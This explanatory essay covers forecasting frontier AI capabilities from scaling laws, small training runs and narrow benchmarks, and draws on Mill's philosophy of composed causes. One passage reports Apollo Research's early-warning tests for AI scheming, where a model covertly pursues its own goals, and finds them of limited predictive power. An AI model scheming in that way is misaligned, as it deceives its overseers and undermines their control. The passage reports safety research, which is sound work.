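# Predicting frontier AI capabilities from narrow benchmarks and small-scale experiments

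## What is being predicted, and from what evidence?

Capability prediction is the attempt to work out what an AI model will be able to do before anyone has built it or fully tested it. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because they are the most expensive to train and test and the most likely to have a new and dangerous ability. Forecasters rely on two cheaper kinds of evidence, small-scale experiments and narrow benchmarks. In a small-scale experiment, they train or test small models to learn about a large one. A narrow benchmark is a fixed set of short, scored problems that tests one kind of ability. Forecasters use it to estimate success on complex tasks, which have many steps that depend on one another and draw on several abilities at once.

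Some of these forecasts have been accurate to within a fraction of a percent, and others have been far off. Their accuracy depends heavily on exactly what the forecaster predicts.

### Training and measuring a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. During pretraining, the first and longest training stage, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

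Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a large sample. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Loss never reaches zero on real text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

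Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, about a thousand times more (Safety Report figure, cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

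Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model uses what it has learned. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This makes forecasting harder because the best-studied forecasts concern pretraining.

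Benchmarks measure what the finished model can do, for example by its accuracy, which is the share of problems it gets right. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems. MMLU contains four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so blind guessing scores 25%. Other benchmarks test agents, which are models inside a scaffold, software that lets them act in steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, an agent has to change a project's code so that automated tests pass. Scores depend partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and test setup that bring out what a model can do, so the same model can score quite differently in two setups.

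### Three inferences that people run together

A claim that a capability was "predictable" can mean that researchers could predict large models' performance from small models, performance on complex tasks from simple tests, or performance in use from test results. Success at one of these kinds of prediction is weak evidence about the others.

The Delphi models show how well small training runs can predict a large one. The Marin community, which develops AI models in the open, trained them as a model ladder, a series that uses one recipe at different compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for the largest run, the 25-billion-parameter model in the calculation above. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of its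 final loss.

This inference assumes that only scale changes between the small models and the large one, and that the trend continues beyond the sizes anyone has measured. Either assumption can fail. Each family of models has its own slope and starting point, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so a trend from one family is valid only for that family's way of scaling up. If a developer switches to different training data partway through a series of models, the trend from the earlier models no longer applies to the later ones.

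Predicting performance on complex tasks from simple tests keeps the model fixed and changes the task. Running one model through an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days. To find a less expensive substitute, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and searched 19 ordinary benchmarks for the short problems whose results best tracked those scores. A weighted sum of the results on 100 of these problems predicted a model's agent score with an average error of under 4 percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent benchmark.

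Song and colleagues explicitly assume that the short problems and the agent tasks draw on overlapping abilities, such as planning, writing code and following instructions. Using a weighted sum also assumes that each ability contributes to the result independently of the others. However, an agent that writes good code but loses track of its plan after forty steps may fail far more often than a measurement of either ability alone would suggest.

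Even when a model is tested and used on the same kind of task, the standard of success can differ. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines one such case. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and a set of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for the reviewers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written.

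Treating the benchmark score as a rate of useful work assumes that the automated tests check for everything the maintainers require. It also assumes that agents and human developers work under the same conditions, but the agents in this study had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise the work after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that results on pre-release tests do not reliably match performance in real settings.

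To predict how much a planned model will help programmers, a company has to make all three inferences in sequence: from small models to the planned one, from short coding problems to long tasks, and from passing tests to producing work that people accept. Errors accumulate across these steps. Marin's 0.2% is a result about loss, and treating it as a result about programming skips most of these inferences.

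### Interpolation, extrapolation and two curves

Interpolation means estimating a value between measured points, and extrapolation means estimating a value outside their range. If we have measured the loss at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, estimating it at 10²⁰ is interpolation and estimating it at 10²³ is extrapolation.

Song and colleagues tested their method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the other 13. On any benchmark, only the best and worst models can lie outside the range of the rest, so the error of under 4 points mostly measures interpolation. A new model stronger than all 14 would be a harder test. Holding back the largest models comes closer to what forecasters face. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI fitted curves to the weaker models and predicted overall benchmark scores across a further tenfold increase in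 scale. The average error was 6 percentage points, and it grew as the predictions extended further.

Published error bars can hide this growth. The standard ones assume that the forecaster has picked the right formula and that the errors follow a bell curve. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) argues that extrapolation systematically violates both assumptions. In its simulations, the true value fell outside the stated range more often than it should have.

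What a forecaster can extrapolate depends on the shape of the curve, and two shapes recur throughout this field. The loss of a well-trained model ladder roughly follows a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose that ten times more compute removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, the part above the floor that no model can get below. Starting from 1.00, the avoidable loss goes to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, with each step costing ten times as much as the last. On ordinary graph paper the curve drops quickly and then flattens out. If both axes are logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the avoidable loss becomes a straight line. (A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, often with separate terms for parameters and data.)

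A straight line is convenient because researchers can estimate its slope from small, cheap models. However, a slight error in the slope becomes a large error when the line is extended far beyond those models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found recognisable scaling laws in models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, but they warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

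Accuracy cannot follow a power law for long, since it has a ceiling at 100% and a floor at zero or at the level of guessing. Forecasters usually fit a sigmoid, or S-curve, which runs flat along the bottom, climbs steeply and flattens again near the top. In its simplest form,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m))),

where x is the logarithm of compute, m is the point at which accuracy reaches 50%, and s sets how steep the climb is. To forecast a large model's score, one has to know m and s.

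Points on the flat lower part provide very little evidence about either. Suppose that on two invented benchmarks, A and B, ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten. Models reach 50% on A at 10²⁴ FLOPs and on B at 10²⁶.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10²¹ | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10²² | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 1% |
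| 10²⁶ | 99% | 50% |

A forecaster with 1,000 problems of each kind, whose largest model used 10²¹ FLOPs, will typically see zero, one or two right answers on A and none on B. One lucky guess could account for the whole difference. Yet at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a model would solve 50% of the problems on A and 1% of those on B. Early improvement is even harder to detect with four-option questions, because a model that only guesses will score 25%, give or take about 1.4 points, on 1,000 questions. An improvement of a tenth of a point is too small to distinguish from that variation. Any curve that starts to rise beyond the largest measured model fits such data about equally well.

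*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delphi models stay at the noise floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs, and that the model at 10²³ FLOPs scores 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a hundred times more compute reduced the error only to 12 points, because most of the added models were still at the noise floor. The Marin team forecast the final loss of these same models to within 0.2%.

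Epoch AI had already concluded in 2023 that prediction requires some visible progress. Researchers call a capability emergent when it appears in large models after smaller ones showed no sign of it. Even a smooth rise can look like emergence if performance follows a sigmoid and the smaller models are on its flat lower end. How flat that end looks depends partly on the measure. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly.

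Task performance need not follow an S-curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on still others.

### Who relies on these predictions

Developers use small-scale experiments to choose a training recipe: the data, the design of the network and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They cannot afford to try every option at full size. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, rather than the final training run, already account for most of the cost of developing a model. They tested where in the network to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, a question that once took the field years to settle. Small models were enough to show that placing these layers before each main block works better as models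 grow.

A developer comparing two training recipes can tolerate a good deal of error, as long as the recipe that does better at small scale also does better at full scale. But safety teams usually need to know at what point a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, so that safeguards are ready by then. The abilities that worry them are often so hard that today's smaller models may still score close to zero on them.

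Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares a planned model with similar existing models to anticipate its risks, and tracks simpler "enabling capabilities" as triggers for further tests. Once a model codes well enough, for example, Meta would typically examine whether it could help with cyberattacks. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written for developers whose models are still below the danger thresholds, includes a commitment to use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model past those thresholds. It also describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

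Triggers of this kind can fail. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, built simpler early-warning tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Its researchers judged the tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, though the set of tests was small. They recommend measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible, which can only be done once there is a model to test.

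Small runs can also serve as a check before a large one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also admitted that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

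## When do laws learned from separate causes hold for their combination?

Every forecast of this kind takes something learned under one set of conditions and applies it under another, such as a larger model, a longer task or a real workplace. The philosopher John Stuart Mill addressed the general problem in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). He observed that very few effects have only one cause. It is often easier to study causes one at a time, so scientists need to know when the laws they learn that way will still hold once the causes act together.

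### Causes that add up

According to Mill, we can predict the joint effect of several causes if the law for each cause acting alone also describes its contribution when they act together. Forces meet this condition. Suppose one force would carry a body 3 metres north in a given time, and another would carry it 4 metres east in the same time. Together they carry it to a point 3 metres north and 4 metres east of where it started, just as they would if they acted one after the other. Neither force alone would produce the 5-metre diagonal path the body takes, but someone who had only seen the forces act separately could have predicted where it would end up.

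Mill named this principle the composition of causes. It covers every case in which the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects, and he counted subtraction as a kind of addition. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level does not change, even though the stream and the drain each move as much water as they would alone.

### Combinations that bring new laws

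Chemical combination is different, because water has none of the properties that chemists observe in hydrogen or oxygen. A chemist of Mill's time could not have predicted what water is like by studying the two gases separately, and had to combine them to find out. Mill called the laws of such compounds heteropathic, meaning that they appear only when causes combine and are not the sum of the causes' separate laws. He thought living bodies were an even stronger case. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and nobody could predict from their properties that it would be able to taste.

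Mill qualified his point about chemistry with the words "at least in the present state of our knowledge". Chemists can now calculate many properties of water from the physics of electrons and nuclei, so a law that looks heteropathic may reflect how little we know about the parts.

Some laws still hold in a chemical compound. Water weighs as much as the hydrogen and oxygen that formed it, though it has few of their other properties. So whether the laws of separate causes hold for their combination depends on which effect we want to predict. Mill believed that they generally do and that new laws appear only at particular points, but he supported this with examples and did not count cases.

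Mill also saw a way to make predictions after composition has failed, because heteropathic laws can compose with one another. Once a simple combination has produced new laws, those laws may still hold unchanged in larger combinations. A physiologist who cannot deduce a muscle's behavior from chemistry can learn it by experiment, and then use that knowledge to work out how a limb will move. Mill thought that all the complicated facts of life might follow from fairly simple laws of life, even though those laws could never be deduced from the laws of the ingredients.

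New laws can also depend on the old ones in a regular way. Mill's example was the chemist Berthollet's rule that two dissolved salts exchange components whenever the exchange would produce a salt that does not dissolve. With this rule, a chemist can predict the outcome for a pair of salts that nobody has mixed before.

Mill also considered what happens when we add more of a single cause instead of combining different kinds. If a force of one hundredweight can pull a body up a slope, a force of two hundredweight can pull up two such bodies. He explained this proportion as ordinary composition, since the larger force amounts to two of the smaller ones acting together. Heat does not always work this way. A certain quantity of heat might make a body expand, twice as much might melt it, and three times as much might decompose it. No ratio connects these effects, because they are not amounts of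 the same thing. Someone who measured the expansion precisely would have a reliable law for it, but could not use that law to predict the melting point.

An abrupt change of this sort can also happen when the laws stay the same. Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, cites a passage where Mill says that the same causes, under the same laws, can produce different kinds of effects when only their proportions differ. Mill had in mind a planet that follows an ellipse because of its own motion and the sun's pull. If it moved fast enough, it would follow an open curve and never return. An astronomer who knows the laws for both causes can calculate the speed at which this happens without ever having seen a planet escape, but an observer who knows only the shapes of past orbits can't.

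### Tendencies and disturbing causes

If causes can cancel each other, laws that describe what always happens, such as "all heavy objects fall," will often be false. Later in *A System of Logic*, Mill concluded that causal laws should describe tendencies, meaning what a cause contributes to an effect even when other causes cancel it. For example, an upward force of one ton cannot lift a three-ton body by itself, but it still makes its full contribution. A scale under the body would read two tons, and the body would rise if wind or water supplied slightly more than two tons of additional lift.

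People often call such cases exceptions to a law, but Mill objected to the word. A balloon rises because the air counteracts its weight. The air also slows every falling stone, but people don't call the stones exceptions. On his account, a disturbing cause operates in all the cases and only becomes conspicuous in the few where it outweighs the cause we had in mind. A failed prediction is therefore a reason to look for another cause, and then to check whether that cause also slightly distorted the predictions that seemed to succeed.

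When the effects of several causes add up, some cancel and the rest merge, and the total does not show what each cause contributed. Mill called this the intermixture of effects. It makes such causes harder to study by experiment than causes that combine chemically, because a chemical product such as water is plainly a new substance that a chemist can examine like any other. When effects add up, an investigator who knows the separate laws can in principle calculate the joint effect, but working back from the joint effect to the separate laws is very hard.

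### Mercury and the deductive method

Mill compared ways of studying a mixed effect by asking how a doctor could find out whether mercury, then a common medicine, cures a certain disease. The doctor could observe, comparing patients who recovered with patients who did not. Mill dismissed this method because so many things affect recovery that some patients will get better without mercury and others will die despite taking it. The doctor could also experiment, giving mercury to many kinds of patients and recording the results. Mill thought this only a little better, because the experimenter does not know everything else that is acting on the patient, and any of it could be responsible for the outcome. He made an exception for a few remedies powerful enough to work in most cases, such as quinine and lime juice.

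He preferred to infer mercury's effect on a sick person from its known properties and the known laws of the body. Testing mercury on a healthy person to learn its general action would be part of this approach, since the doctor would still have to infer the effect on the disease.

Mill was too pessimistic about experiments. In a modern clinical trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2001) explains in *Modularity* that successful randomisation spreads the other causes of recovery equally between the treated and untreated groups, including causes that nobody has identified. The difference between the groups then shows what the treatment did. But this result is an average for the patients in the trial, and a doctor cannot learn from it what will happen when the drug is combined with a second drug that none of them took.

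Mill's preferred approach, the deductive method, has three steps. The first is to find the law of each separate cause, if possible from cases where that cause acts alone or where the influence of the others is already known. For example, nobody could have discovered the laws of motion by watching bodies held still by opposing forces.

The next step is to calculate what the causes will do together. Sometimes we can't do this even when we know every law involved. Mill pointed out that mathematicians had only approximate solutions for the motion of three bodies that attract one another by gravity.

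In the last step, verification, the investigator compares the calculated result with observed cases of the combination. Mill wrote that without this step the method produces little better than guesswork. He required at least some of the test cases to be as complex as any case to which the investigator means to apply the result. If a prediction fails, the theory is not reliable until the investigator finds out why or at least has a plausible explanation. A failure can also reveal a missing cause. The measured speed of sound once disagreed with the calculated speed because the calculation left out the heat that sound waves generate as they compress the air.

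Mill expected the method to suit the study of society, where experiments are rarely possible. Christoph Schmidt-Petri explains in *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008) that Mill's economics starts from the desire for wealth, then adds two causes that constantly oppose it, dislike of labour and the wish to enjoy expensive things now. Other disturbing causes come and go, so the economist should predict only a tendency.

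The human mind was a more mixed case. In Book VI of the treatise, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume VIII*, Mill wrote of "psychological chemistry", in which simple feelings generate complex ones that have to be studied in their own right. He also warned there about what he called empirical laws, regularities that hold wherever anyone has looked but that nobody has explained. For example, old people are cautious, which Mill explained by saying that most of them have seen a good deal of harm come from carelessness. If that is right, an old person who has lived a sheltered life will be as careless as anyone, so knowing the explanation helps us see where the regularity stops. Until an empirical law had been explained, Mill thought it unsafe to apply it far beyond the times, places and circumstances in which it was observed.

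### Does a cause keep its tendency in every setting?

All of this depends on causes behaving consistently from one combination to the next. Cartwright has built a theory of science on a strong version of that idea. In a 1989 book she equated Mill's tendencies with what she calls capacities, real powers that things possess. Her chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* treats these capacities as more basic than laws of nature. On this view, laws hold only where parts with stable capacities operate repeatedly in a favourable arrangement. The planetary system is a naturally occurring example, but engineers and experimenters create most of these arrangements.

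On this view, a regularity found in a laboratory may depend on the laboratory's setup and disappear outside it. Cartwright said in an interview with Walmsley, *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, that she would generalise to the kinds of case that have proven to work, and called any broader induction "a kind of leap of faith".

Scholars dispute whether Mill himself believed in such powers. Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach argued in 1961 that he had contradicted himself. His stated view was that causation is only one kind of event regularly following another. On that view, a law is false if its effect fails to appear, and Mill could save it only by assuming a hidden power that was still acting. Cartwright accepted this argument and took it as evidence that Mill, like her, believed in powers.

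Schmidt-Petri replies that Mill was making a point about wording. Mill said that scientists should state their laws in terms of tendencies, and he used the word only for causes already known to compose. If substances A and B react to form X, but A, B and C together form Y, it would be odd to say that A and B still tended to form X and C held them back. Mill did not talk about chemistry that way. In her reply in the same volume, Cartwright concedes that Schmidt-Petri is probably right about Mill, but she still believes in tendencies herself.

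On this reading, we may speak of a tendency only after finding that causes compose, so calling something a tendency gives us no reason to expect composition in a new case. Schmidt-Petri admits that, as far as he knows, Mill never explained how stable he expected composition to be from one context to another. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to make predictions, because they have to deal with new contexts.

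Cartwright has also questioned whether the separate contributions exist at all. She argued that a body that always moves north-east never makes a purely northward movement, so the northward part is only a device for calculation. Spurrett answers with the case of a heavy, electrically charged body that hangs motionless because an electric force balances its weight. If only the total force is real, no force acts on the body, and we can't explain why it stays up. Treating both forces as real explains why it hangs there and predicts that it will fall when it loses its charge. This seems the better account, at least for forces, because it correctly predicts what would happen if one of the causes changed.

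Contributions need not combine by simple addition. Spurrett cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defines the "sum" of several causes as whatever function correctly gives their joint effect and holds that only experience can show which function that is. Ducheyne, in *J.S. Mill's Canons of Induction*, finds that Mill's method lacks the same requirement. To get from simple cases to complex ones, an investigator needs a further law about how the parts combine, and that law must also come from observation.

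Another difficulty is that some causes cannot be varied separately in the first place. In Cartwright's example, a single toaster lever pushes up the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nobody can move one without the other while the toaster remains intact. Medical researchers face a milder form of the problem, since giving patients a drug also gives them the feeling that someone is looking after them. The researchers give the comparison group a dummy treatment so that both groups have this feeling and its effect cancels out.

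Ducheyne compared successive editions of Mill's treatise and found that Mill became less confident in the method. Early on, Mill held that a properly conducted induction was absolutely certain and that later experience would never overturn it. He toned down such statements in later editions, and by 1872 he was advising readers to act on well-tested generalisations while remaining open to contrary facts. He revised unevenly, so the final edition contains both attitudes. The later one is much easier to defend, given what he had said about unknown causes.

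### Conditions for predicting AI capabilities

Mill wrote about forces, chemicals, medicines and nations, so his account applies to language models only by analogy. The causes are either what developers put into a model, such as parameters, data and post-training, or the abilities the model draws on during a task. The effect is a loss, a benchmark score or success at a task.

Forecasting a large model's capabilities from small models is like predicting what happens as a solid is heated. The forecaster adds more of the same causes and assumes that there is no melting point ahead. Most scaling laws are empirical laws in Mill's sense, because researchers fit them to results without being able to say fully why they hold. An emergent capability may mark a change in the underlying law, as a melting point does, or it may be the steep part of a single S-curve. In the second case, the law stays the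 same, as it does when a planet escapes from its orbit.

Forecasting performance on complex tasks from simple tests is more like predicting the motion of a body pushed both north and east, because it combines abilities that were measured separately. When the forecast concerns real work, the main worry is that something the test excluded, such as a maintainer's standards for readable code, could change the result.

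Mill's account sets three conditions for trusting any of these forecasts.

**The separate laws can be isolated.** Model ladders meet this condition fairly well because they hold the training recipe fixed while the scale changes. Isolating an ability is much harder. A maths word problem tests reading as well as arithmetic, so a low score does not show which is weak. The effects of training data can also be hard to separate. If a developer adds computer code while keeping the total amount of text fixed, something else must be reduced, and either change could explain a difference in the model's scores.

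**The laws persist in combination, and the forecaster knows how they combine.** With two causes, A and B, this takes four measurements: the score with neither (y₀), with A alone (y_A), with B alone (y_B) and with both (y_AB). The departure from simple addition is

y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test. Adding training data of type A raises the score to 50%, and adding type B instead raises it to 46%. If the effects add, using both should give 56%. A score of 49% would be 7 points short, and measuring A and B separately would not have revealed the shortfall.

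A harmful effect can still combine predictably with other effects. If type B lowered the score by 4 points whether or not type A was present, the forecaster could subtract 4. Interference between capabilities spoils a forecast when the size of the interference depends on what else the model has learned, or when nobody has measured it.

The choice of scale also matters. Suppose the model starts at 80% accuracy, A alone raises it to 90%, and B alone raises it to 95%. Adding the gains would give 105%, which is impossible. We can instead multiply the improvements in odds. At 80%, the model gives 4 right answers for every wrong one. A raises these odds from 4 to 9 and B raises them from 4 to 19, so together they would give odds of about 43 to 1, or 97.7%. Neither rule is correct by definition. As Nagel's point implies, only results from actual combinations can show which one works. The forecaster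 should choose the rule before seeing the result in question, because someone with enough freedom to change the scale afterwards can make almost any outcome look like composition.

**Someone has checked the result on combined cases.** The Marin team did this with its registered forecast for its largest Delphi model. That check supports using the same method to forecast loss with a similar recipe and at similar scales. It offers much less support for forecasting accuracy, since causes may compose for one effect and not for another. For example, the weights of hydrogen and oxygen add up to the weight of water, but their other properties don't combine this way.

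Mill's standard of equal complexity is especially hard to meet for frontier models, because every test case available before such a model exists is smaller or simpler than the model itself. The nearest substitute is to predict the results of the largest existing models using only results from smaller ones, as Epoch AI did.

AI developers have one advantage over Mill's doctor. They can train two small models that differ in only one ingredient, or run the same finished model on a task repeatedly with a single change each time. They can therefore follow Mill's suggestion about heteropathic laws and study small combinations directly. For example, before predicting how an agent will do on a task that requires planning, coding and web searches, they could test it on tasks that require two of the three. If a new pattern appears in the pairs, they can measure it and use it in the forecast for the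 full task. They still have to check that forecast against tasks that need all three.

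## How well do small training runs predict the loss of large ones?

Loss is the property of large models that forecasters predict best. When a developer trains a larger model on more text with the same recipe, the loss usually follows the curve already visible in smaller runs. The hard parts are fitting that curve accurately and knowing how far to extend it.

### The loss formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the standard formula in 2022. For a well-tuned model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the loss is

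L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite amount of training text. Forecasters estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from small runs.

The formula adds the separate effects of parameters and data, so doubling N removes the same amount of loss however much text the model reads. This can only be approximately true. The formula gives an infinite loss for a model that has read nothing, but a real untrained model guesses at random and has a finite loss. The formula also implies that loss keeps falling as N grows, even if D stays fixed. In reality, a network with far more parameters than training examples can start to memorise its training text and get worse on new text. The formula works best between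 these extremes, where models have plenty of fresh text.

A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to divide it between parameters and text, because C is about 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best division:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, making the model slightly larger lowers the parameter term by exactly as much as the lost text raises the data term. N^α therefore grows in proportion to D^β, while N times D grows in proportion to C. Solving for each gives

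N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Putting these back into the formula shows how the reducible loss, L − E, falls when the developer spends every budget in the best way:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the last exponent about −0.154. A hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.154), or about 0.49. To get this reduction, the developer would make the model 8 times as large and train it on 12.5 times as much text. If E were 1.70 and the reducible loss started at 0.40, the total loss would fall from 2.10 to about 1.90.

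The exponent varies between training recipes. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) found an exponent of −0.091 for one series of their own models and cite −0.177 for a series that Microsoft trained. A hundredfold increase in compute would leave 66% of the reducible loss in the first series and 44% in the second. Some of this gap may come from uncertainty about E, since a fit with a lower E usually has a shallower slope.

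### Larger models or more text?

Scaling laws became influential in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. Wolfe reports in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that they trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

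Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. To test this directly, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. By this standard, developers who had followed the 2020 advice had built models that were too large and trained them on too little text.

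Lourie and colleagues credit Tomer Porian and colleagues with finding the cause of the disagreement in 2024. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had differed in how they counted parameters, how long they warmed up the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size. Porian and colleagues found that the cause Hoffmann's team had suspected made little difference, which was that Kaplan's team had not matched the later decrease in the learning rate to the length of each run.

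All three causes distort small models more than large ones. For example, a researcher might count a model's size without its output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token. The dimensions that Lourie and colleagues give for their models imply that this layer makes up 93% of the smallest one and 19% of the largest. Leaving it out makes the small models look far smaller but hardly changes the large ones, which alters the slope of any line through them.

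The best split of compute between model size and training text is also hard to measure, because the loss barely changes around it. With Hoffmann's exponents, doubling the best model size and halving the text raises the reducible loss by only 2%. Using four times the best size and a quarter of the text raises it by 9%, which takes about 75% more compute to make up. Small errors in measured loss can therefore greatly change the recommended model size while hardly affecting a forecast of the loss. This may be why Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable scaling law from each of six ways of counting parameters.

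A fitted law's recommendations still depend on the shapes and learning rates of the models used to fit it, as McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemstones*. They released more than 4,000 saved checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters that varied in both.

### How small can the models be?

The loss formula describes models with good hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Earlier surveys had concluded that scaling laws from models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues suspected that researchers had not tuned the hyperparameters of those models well enough.

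They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on web text selected for its educational value. For each run they chose random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fitted the formula to the best results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on the 268-million-parameter model, which takes about 64 times as much compute to train as the largest model in the fit.

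The number of combinations made a dramatic difference:

| Combinations tried per model size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is a form of loss that can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently.) Four random combinations will therefore all miss this range 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger one. With 64 combinations, the smaller model's chance of a miss falls to about 1 in 200.

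Poor tuning also biases the forecast. If the small models are tuned less well than the larger ones, the fitted line is too steep, and the forecast for a much larger model will tend to be too optimistic.

Lourie and colleagues measure the difficulty of tuning by the "effective number" of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. As the models grew, γ fell to one. In their analysis, the error left after trying M random combinations of settings shrinks as M^(−2/γ), so trying four times as many combinations halves the error when γ is 4 and divides it by 16 when γ is 1.

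Other improvements made an already visible law more accurate. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and amount of text halved the squared error on the test model. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of each run cut it by 98%. Forcing α and β to be equal made little difference. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, which means many university groups could run a search of this kind.

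But a curve that fits small runs well may still predict much larger ones badly. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of their small runs. The resulting curves agreed closely over the measured range but diverged beyond it, largely because the estimated irreducible loss varied so much between fits. Two invented laws illustrate this. Law A is 1.70 + 1.00 × C^(−0.154) and law B is 1.40 + 1.30 × C^(−0.108), where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

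| Relative compute | Loss under law A | Loss under law B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
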